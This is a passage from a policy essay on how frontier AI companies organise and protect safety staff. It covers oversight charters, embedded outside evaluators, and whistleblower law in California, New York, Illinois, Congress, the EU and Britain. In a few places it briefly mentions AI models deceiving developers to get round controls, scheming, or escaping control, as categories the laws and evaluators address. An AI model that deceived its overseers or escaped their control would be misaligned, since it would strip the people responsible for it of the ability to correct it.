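The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, describes something close to the three layers. Its eighth commitment asks signatories to say who oversees, owns and monitors catastrophic and other large-scale risks, and who gives assurance that the controls work. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development. On a plain reading, this excludes a head of safety who also manages model development. Gomez and colleagues point out that the results of the checks must reach the board or an equivalent body, but that the company decides who carries them out.

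The same commitment covers resources, explicitly including computing power as well as people, money and access to information. A signatory that left its safety researchers without computing power for months would therefore risk breaching the code.

The provisions on staff are weaker. The code asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture and lists signs of one, including enough independence for the people who assess risks, anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against workers who take well-founded information about such risks to the authorities. Retaliation includes bad performance reviews and hostile treatment as well as dismissal. But the items are examples, so a company can sign without promising each of them. The protection against retaliation also concerns information taken to the authorities, and Ines's memo never left the company. Meta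 declined to sign the code.

### Should safety staff sit apart?

Musk answered criticism of xAI by saying that safety is everyone's job. Some factories run on that principle. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it when they suspect a fault. At a company where only the chief executive can stop a launch, employees lack that power, and making safety everyone's job lets each person assume that somebody else has the time for it.

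A better objection is that separate teams lose influence and knowledge. Engineers stop inviting them to design meetings, so they first see a model when it is nearly finished and hard to change. Their requests start to look like interference from another department. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a separate identity, two prominent leaders and a public promise of chips, but it did not get the chips. Auditors face the same problem, and Gomez and colleagues count closeness to the teams as the main advantage of employing auditors directly.

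Safety staff spread among the product teams answer to product managers. Much of the disagreement over whether to place them there goes away if a company separates where people work from who controls their careers. An evaluator could sit with the product engineers every day while a head of safety outside the product line sets their pay, assigns their work and decides their promotion. Boeing tried something like this after the 737 MAX crashes, but some engineers still reported to their old supervisors in practice. Evaluators will also want to get on with the engineers they sit beside, whoever they report to, so a company might move evaluators to a different product every year or two.

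### A veto in the wrong hands

A company can wear down the people who hold a consent right, as happened at Boeing. A holder could also misuse the right by refusing too readily, for example because they oppose the company's whole business or because they are cautious and haven't read the evidence.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a useful way to limit the damage a halt could do. In her design for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task, even junior technical staff could briefly halt a training run. They would have to justify the halt in writing within an hour or so, and each extension would need a more senior signature, up to the board. To pass certain checkpoints, such as putting a model to work inside the project, the technical teams would have to convince a large majority of the board that it was safe. She acknowledges that someone could use the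 power to halt training for sabotage, and suggests that project leaders worried about this could let staff request a pause and require a quick answer.

A private company with rivals loses more from a long halt than a government project with none, so it would probably choose shorter limits. But the principle still applies, because if a refusal expires unless the board renews it, one person cannot hold up a product for long on a whim. Written reasons also let auditors check the officer's decisions. An officer who has approved 50 releases without a question deserves as much scrutiny as one who has refused ten in a row.

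Safety staff also disagree with each other. To handle these disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows a procedure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose employees can take a technical disagreement to a three-person panel, ideally made up of experts from outside their chain of command. Employees can stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and they can appeal. She notes that fear still deters people from using such channels, and that some have faced retaliation even where the rules forbid it.

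### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators do not depend on the company for their careers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too.

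More than 100 researchers and others soon signed a letter on what would make such evaluators credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, to be neither owned nor governed by AI companies, to have no other significant business with the company, and to receive no payment that depends on their findings.

The two companies then wrote quite different terms. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic, from October, with Apollo Research's at OpenAI, from November. Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers.

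| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them | Freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Off limits | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Whatever falls outside the agreed scope |
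| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, though not because a finding is unfavourable |

The details on Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and not all of them get METR's terms. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

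OpenAI's rule on conversations with Apollo matters most for its own safety staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company would therefore know about the contact before the employee had disclosed anything. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

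In his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and thinks the evaluators are well chosen, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since few employees work under such rules. He also thinks Goodfire, another of the four organisations involved, is doing something closer to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks.

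Anthropic's more generous terms still leave too few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that a team trying to read everything an employee can read would spend most of its time keeping up. Anthropic itself makes the comparison with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners. Those examiners also come from the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and could decline to invite them back.

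Legislation could change who chooses the evaluators. Amodei's outline of November 2026 would make such evaluators compulsory. They could come from the government or from private organisations that it licenses, much as bank supervisors do, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but asks what happens when an evaluator finds something and the company ignores it. None of the outline's five headings covers the standing of the company's own safety staff, who will usually be the first to know what the evaluators should examine.

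### A charter in eight clauses

Ines's employer could adopt the following charter without a change in the law. The periods and majorities are only examples, and a company that releases models every month might want shorter periods.

1. The board safety committee appoints the head of safety assessment, reviews that person's work and sets the pay, which does not depend on launch dates, revenue or the share price. The head of safety assessment does the same for the evaluators. This stops a chief executive from choosing the person who checks the chief executive's launches, and it means that Ines's next performance review is not in the hands of a manager with a launch on Thursday.

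2. The company may dismiss, demote or reassign safety staff, or close their team, only for misconduct, poor work or a genuine lack of need, which it must prove to the committee in writing. The employee can answer before the committee decides. In an urgent leak inquiry the company may suspend access to particular files in the meantime. Without this clause, a manager could move Ines to another project on Wednesday night and let her successor sign.

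3. The committee sets the safety budget two years ahead, including a fixed quantity of computing power, and publishes how much the company delivered. This stops managers from turning down requests for chips one at a time, as they reportedly did with Superalignment.

4. Safety staff may read the logs, test results and fault reports for every model, including models that only the company uses, and may run their own tests. Anyone who refuses them must explain the refusal to the committee within one working day. The clause is aimed at the slide with the 99% pass rate, which Ines had no means of checking.

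5. No model goes to customers, or to work on building other models, until the head of safety assessment agrees. A refusal needs written reasons within two working days and lapses after 14 days unless the committee renews it. Two-thirds of the committee can overrule it, also in writing. The consent right blocks pressure from the launch date, and the expiry limits the harm from a careless or hostile veto.

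6. Safety reports go to the committee unedited and at the same moment as they go to the chief executive. An evaluator who disagrees with the head of safety assessment can ask for a panel of three people from outside the chain of command, and can stay anonymous by using a representative. This keeps executives from softening bad news on its way up, and it gives staff a way round a head of safety who has grown too friendly with the product teams.

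7. The company gives staff a written list of the outside evaluators they may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the channels they may use. Within those limits the conversations are private, and the company may not later treat them as misconduct. After the dismissals of October 2026, OpenAI's staff said to be afraid of talking to outsiders had no such list to rely on.

8. Internal audit checks every year whether the company has kept the other clauses, and nobody audits a team they left less than 12 months ago. Changing the charter takes two-thirds of the board, the agreement of outside trustees who own no shares, and 90 days' public notice. The company also tells its regulator within a week if the head of safety assessment leaves. This clause is for the day when new directors arrive with other priorities. They could still abolish the charter if the trustees agreed, but staff and regulators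 would have three months to object.

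## What does the law protect when safety staff speak up?

Without a charter like that, Ines has only the law to rely on. Most American employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none. Whistleblower laws are exceptions, but each one forbids punishment only for certain reports to certain recipients. The company can still dismiss an employee whose report falls outside those limits.

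Congress has mostly written these exceptions for one industry at a time, after a disaster. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of finance, where the Enron fraud and the 2008 crisis each led to new protections. No federal law does the same for AI. One federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they are government employees. Most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and an evaluator who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon often can't name a law the company is breaking.

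Confidentiality agreements make this worse, because an employee who describes the danger may also be revealing a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But that protection again depends on a suspected violation, and it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers.

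### Shares in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed it, wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then violated it, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Piper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, put the likely value in the millions of dollars.

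Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's ban on criticism, with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage and released most former employees from the ban. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it.

Publicity ended the dispute, and no court ruled on whether OpenAI could have taken the shares. Employees of another developer with a similar clause would therefore have no precedent to rely on. The agreement's timing also favored the company, because people received it as they left, when they had the most to lose and when laws that protect "employees" may no longer have covered them.

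In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, since many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to do four things:

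1. Stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks.
2. Set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Refrain from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. Each employee would have to judge when the other routes had failed and which secrets the public needed to know, and someone who judged badly could help a rival or a weapon-maker. The second request is much easier to defend, and California has since made most of it law.

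### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety work. It also adds a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the full text of both parts.

The chapter protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The incidents include:

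- someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in a way that leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- developers losing control of a model, with death or injury as a result;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe;
- an actual catastrophe.

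Ines, as an evaluator, is almost certainly a covered employee, but her colleagues' status is less clear. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading of the term would cover anyone responsible for information security, because those employees guard the model weights. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

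SB 53 protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. Such breaches include making a false public statement about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the company's published safety framework. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, so one who makes an honest and sensible mistake is still protected.

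The report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A frontier developer may not punish an employee for such a report or make a rule or contract that prevents one, so a confidentiality agreement can't stop Ines from writing to the attorney general. The company must tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or once a year in writing. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law overall but counts these notices among its strengths.

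Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

Unlike OpenAI's framework, this gives safety staff a route to the board that the chief executive doesn't control. The route is slow, though, and if Ines uses the channel on Tuesday, the directors might not learn of the broken filter until three months after the launch. LawAI notes that the legal standards also don't quite match. She needs only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. So if someone works out who she is, she could have used the channel properly and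 still have no claim under this part of the law.

### Proving retaliation in California

Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for a safety report, so the rules on proof matter. Suppose Ines writes to the attorney general in May and loses her job in July after a poor performance review. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, though it need not be the only reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

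Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute in which this kind of rule might matter. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who in the preceding weeks had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Without more evidence, outsiders can't tell who is right. Shifting the burden of proof puts more of the risk from that uncertainty on the employer, which holds the records.

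An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before trial. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence, and the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. An appeal does not suspend the order. For a researcher whose knowledge of a model goes out of date in months, an early order to restore the job could be worth more than damages several years later. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct in the meantime.

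Employees who win their case can recover damages and legal fees. The government's own penalty is small, at up to $10,000 per violation according to LawAI, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own safety framework. The smaller fine would have little effect on a company with billions in revenue, so deterrence depends mainly on employees' willingness to sue and the resulting bad publicity.

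### Dangers and people that SB 53 leaves out

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share value doesn't count as damage. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, and that nobody can estimate the toll of a new AI danger that precisely. A model that killed hundreds of people in separate accidents might not qualify either.

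The incident must also result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Ines's discovery doesn't fit any of these. The filter she tested fails when a person asks the model for help with hacking. A human would therefore be directing the attack, and the law excludes such attacks however much damage they do. The safety executive's concerns about children would probably have fallen outside the definition too, though both problems might seem serious to any reasonable colleague.

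Ines's better argument is that her company broke its own rules. If its published framework promises that a hacking filter will work before release, launching with a known hole in the filter could violate SB 53, and she could report that. Staff can safely report less when a framework is vague. If a company has promised only to consider safeguards "as appropriate", an employee will struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that it broke its promise.

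Employees outside safety roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, to a government agency or a manager. It doesn't protect an engineer on a product team who reports a danger that breaks no law.

Neither law covers contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models and test their safety. A contractor who had worked full-time for one company for years could argue in court that they were really an employee. It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers people who have left, because it defines a covered employee by their current responsibilities. Kokotajlo's case shows why a former employee might need protection. SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers' relatives either, and LawAI notes that in the San Francisco area both members of a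 couple often work in AI.

The law applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI knew of two such companies, OpenAI and xAI, and there are probably more now. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could affect staff on military or intelligence work.

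Even a protected report may not lead to any action. LawAI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and no federal authority has established that it is responsible for such dangers. The attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security.

### New York and Illinois

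New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no protections for employees. The original bill included them, but legislators removed them in an amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the bill largely rewritten on the model of SB 53, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports, but the rewrite did not restore the protections.

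New York's safety staff still have an advantage over California's, because the state's general whistleblower law is stronger. Since it was amended in 2021, it has protected private-sector workers who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct breaks no law. LawAI notes that harm to a single person can be enough. The Central New York Business Journal quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Jessica Ramos, as saying that it also covers independent contractors. Ines's memo about the filter would have a better chance of being protected under this law than under SB 53 if it went to a supervisor or a public body. But New York doesn't require an anonymous channel or regular reports to directors.

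Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of the whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53, including its definition of a covered employee. SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these requirements as going further than California.

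The new Illinois act leaves out the parts of SB 53 that help an employee in court. It doesn't shift the burden of proof or provide for legal fees or early court orders, and it creates no right to sue. An employee would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends to also cover good-faith reports of violations of the new AI law.

That general act protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger. It has no threshold of 50 casualties and isn't limited to risk staff, so an Illinois evaluator would probably do better to rely on it than on the newer one. Neither law clearly covers contractors, although an earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers on critical harms as employees.

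Employees are normally covered by the law of the place where they work, and few of the people who test frontier models work in Illinois. For most safety staff in the United States, the gaps in California's law therefore matter more than the strengths of the Illinois law.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would apply nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors.

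Workers could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is broadly a weakness that could let a foreign power or a thief obtain the technology. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law in developing or using AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker would only need to reasonably believe that one of these has occurred.

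The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have never read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would probably cover Ines's broken filter, even though a human would be directing the attack. The wording about a failure to respond could still cause trouble. On Tuesday afternoon her company has only just heard about the fault, so it has not yet failed to respond, though it will have by Thursday's launch.

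Workers could take their report to Congress, federal authorities or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could win their job back and twice the pay they had lost, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. No agreement or condition of employment could waive these rights, so a company couldn't offer departing employees shares in exchange for giving them up. The ban on waivers would also cover arbitration clauses, in which a new employee promises to take any future dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Congress can ban such clauses, but states have trouble doing so because a federal statute protects arbitration agreements.

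The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's announcement on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, reports that 22 organisations wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending in November.

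This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then dies. Supporters can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start again in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

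A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a broad bipartisan draft that includes whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues rate them less highly than Grassley's. Such a law could help or harm safety staff, depending on what it did to state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if Congress cancelled state rules on frontier AI without replacing the employee protections, California's safety staff would lose SB 53's anonymous channel and its protection for reporting dangers that break no law. They would probably keep the state's general whistleblower law, which is not specific to AI and puts the same burden of proof on the employer.

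Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

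### Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than any of the American laws. It extends to contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former employees, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

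The directive protects reports of actual or very likely breaches, but not reports of dangers that involve no breach. This gap is smaller for AI because the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the law. In California, protection for a similar report would depend much more on what the company had chosen to promise.

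Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Workers can also go directly to the authorities, and in some cases to the public, for example when they have good reason to believe there is an imminent danger. If a company then punishes them, the law presumes that the report was the reason unless the company proves otherwise. Workers can't waive these rights by signing a contract.

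In November 2025 the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers. People can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and exchange messages with the office through an encrypted inbox. The office can investigate general-purpose models itself, so it is clearer who could act on a report sent there than on one sent to California's attorney general.

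An OpenAI evaluator in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's reporting channel, but the EU whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries. If the evaluator were fired, a California court would apply California law. SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the recipients of protected reports. It is uncertain whether the state's general whistleblower law covers reports to a foreign agency, so relying on it would be risky. European law may therefore be most useful to these employees when they can stay anonymous.

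British law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and other frontier developers have offices there. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers, including many contractors, who make disclosures they reasonably believe are in the public interest and tend to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including danger to any individual's health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and the danger need not be illegal.

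British law protects reports to the employer most readily. Workers can also report to listed official bodies, each covering its own subject, and the tests are stricter for wider disclosures, such as those to the press. The list has no general AI regulator because Britain doesn't have one, so a worker with a concern about a frontier model might have to guess which regulator to approach. A contract can't remove the right to make a protected disclosure. A worker who loses their job for making one can claim uncapped compensation, and an employee has seven days to ask a tribunal to keep their contract going until the case is decided.

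### Can safety staff talk to an outside evaluator?

Safety staff who work with outside evaluators such as METR have to share information with them. Tomek Korbak says a manager gave his contact with METR as the reason for his dismissal in October 2026, while OpenAI says the reason was mishandled information. Koch reports that the three dismissed researchers wrote that they did not believe they had gone "outside the mandates of our jobs". No court has considered the case, but the text of SB 53 is fairly clear on the general question.

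Korbak was probably a covered employee, since he worked on detecting misbehaviour in models. But the whistleblower chapter doesn't protect an employee who gives information to METR, even about a catastrophic risk. METR is a nonprofit, not the attorney general or a federal authority. It doesn't manage OpenAI's staff, and its own staff are not OpenAI employees with the power to correct a problem there. The general law doesn't protect the employee either, because it covers only disclosures to government bodies and people inside the company.

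Much of what staff tell evaluators wouldn't qualify for legal protection, because explaining how a log works or which tests the company ran does not disclose a danger or a breach.

California's general whistleblower law protects a report whether or not making it is among the employee's duties. Federal employees have had more difficulty. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, a 2026 bill from Grassley would undo court decisions that held them to a stricter test of retaliation when reporting was part of their work. SB 53's whistleblower chapter doesn't address whether it covers reports made as part of the job, but it protects people because of their safety jobs, so excluding those reports would make little sense.

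An employee in this position might still have an indirect claim. If Korbak gave one of his warnings about monitorability to a manager, and had reasonable cause to believe that the decline in monitorability created a specific and substantial danger of a model escaping control, the warning could be protected. If he then showed that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. But a general decline in monitorability may not be specific enough, and a company with evidence of a real confidentiality breach could meet even the stricter standard.

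An employee with a serious concern is safer putting it in writing to a manager before discussing it with an evaluator. This creates a report that the law recognises, although it doesn't excuse a breach of confidentiality.

The other laws give different answers, as the table shows.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does a lawful danger count? | Is an outside evaluator a recognised recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
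| California's SB 53 | Employees in risk roles | Yes, above a very high threshold | No |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes | No |
| Illinois's general law, with SB 315 | Employees | Yes | Possibly |
| S. 1792 (not yet law) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Yes | No |
| EU directive | Almost anyone who works with the company | No, but ignoring a large-scale risk may break the AI Act | Not by default |
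| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including many contractors | Yes | Yes, if the employer's procedure allows it |

Illinois protects a report to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. This could include a report to a supervisor at an evaluator under contract. The clause SB 315 adds on violations of the AI law does not specify a recipient, so it may cover a report to an evaluator with no contract. No court has interpreted either provision in a case about AI.

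British law comes closest to answering this directly. It treats a worker's qualifying disclosure to an outsider as a disclosure to the employer if the worker makes it under a procedure the employer has authorised. A company that told its staff to raise dangers with METR would therefore find it hard to punish them for doing so. But the procedure has to exist, and the three researchers had no clear written rules to point to.

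Evaluators have even less protection. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, so a developer that dislikes a finding can end the contract. The law also lets a developer restrict contact between its staff and evaluators, including through terms like those OpenAI set for Apollo Research, because it bans only rules that stop staff from reporting to the four recipients it names.

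The *Right to Warn* letter asked in 2024 for a way to raise concerns with an independent organisation. SB 53 includes the letter's routes to directors and regulators but omits this one. California could close the gap by adding a fifth recipient, any outside assessor the developer has hired to examine catastrophic risks. The developer would have chosen the assessor and agreed on confidentiality terms beforehand, so the risk to its secrets would be modest. Illinois will need to address the problem sooner than most states, because from 2028 it will require large developers to hire independent auditors and give them the materials they reasonably need. SB 315's whistleblower section does not list those auditors among the people staff may safely tell.

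## Do whistleblower protections work in practice?

A law against retaliation can keep a worker employed, expose a hidden danger, or discourage a company from creating the danger. Evidence that a law does one of these things is weak evidence that it does the others. For example, an engineer can win her job back two years after the product she warned about went on sale. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so nearly all the evidence comes from older laws on fraud and workplace safety.

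### Keeping the job

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, investigates retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws, in fields from aviation to food. The federal AI bill, S. 1792, would also have workers take retaliation complaints to the Labor Department first. The table totals the outcomes OSHA published for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. Its last column covers the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal and which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud.

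| Outcome | All laws | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 203 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| The two sides settled | 4,570 (24%) | 156 (19%) |
| OSHA dismissed it | 10,808 (57%) | 466 (58%) |
| The worker withdrew it | 3,097 (16%) | 83 (10%) |
| The worker took it to federal court instead | 325 (2%) | 89 (11%) |

The totals don't include the terms of settlements, which could be a large payment or a month's wages and a neutral reference. So between 1% and 25% of these workers got a result they would call a success.

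Many Sarbanes-Oxley complaints were rejected without anyone deciding whether the company had punished the worker for speaking up. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* coded every decision from the act's first three years, more than 700 in all. OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of 361 cases, and Labor Department judges did so in 6 of 93 appeals. Two-thirds of OSHA's rejections, and 95% of the judges', rested on procedure or on the legal limits of the act. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that most complaints lack merit, as company lawyers argued in 2010, when the Center for Public Integrity (2010) counted 25 claims upheld and 1,066 dismissed since 2002.

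A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day filing deadline. Others had reported fraud in general, but officials required a report of securities fraud. Employees won 56% of the few cases in which judges considered why they had lost their jobs. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 2010, but OSHA's recent figures are no better than the early ones. Moberly's results suggest that a whistleblower law's limits on which claims qualify matter at least as much as its remedies, and SB 53's limits are narrow.

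The process is also slow. By law, OSHA has 90 days to investigate a complaint about workplace safety. In early 2020 it took an average of 279 days to close a case, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. The worst figures come from the region that includes California. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) examined 75 cases, nearly all from that region, and found that 88% missed the legal deadline, by an average of 634 days. In 72 of the 75, investigators skipped at least part of an essential step, such as interviewing witnesses or having a supervisor review the work.

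The auditors found no sign that investigators favoured employers, and could not tell whether fuller investigations would have changed the results. A former investigator who had complained about the office chose 15 of the cases, so the sample may make the region look somewhat worse than it was. Investigators there also had about twice the caseload of investigators nationally.

OSHA has since become faster. In its 2027 budget request, it reports that the average open case was 151 days old in 2025, down from 187 a year earlier, though the age of an open case is usually shorter than the time it takes to finish one. But its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to about 114, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. The Department of Labor also wants to move responsibility for every whistleblower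 law OSHA handles, except the main workplace safety act, to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would presumably handle any AI whistleblower law too.

### What speaking up costs

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. More than a third of all employees who exposed a fraud hid their identities.

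A larger study, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, had less bleak results. It covered up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and receive part of the money recovered. More than a third said their employer had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. But among 89 people whose careers the researchers traced on a networking site, the average whistleblower had a new job within about a year, and 52% of the new jobs were at least as good as the old ones.

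Whistleblowers' incomes were still 7% to 9% lower than those of similar colleagues as much as ten years after they blew the whistle. The estimate is rough because Dey and colleagues inferred income from the neighbourhood where each person lived. Most of the loss fell on rank-and-file staff, and managers lost little. Safety researchers at AI developers are probably more like the managers, since other employers want to hire them. But their shares could still be at risk, as Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI showed.

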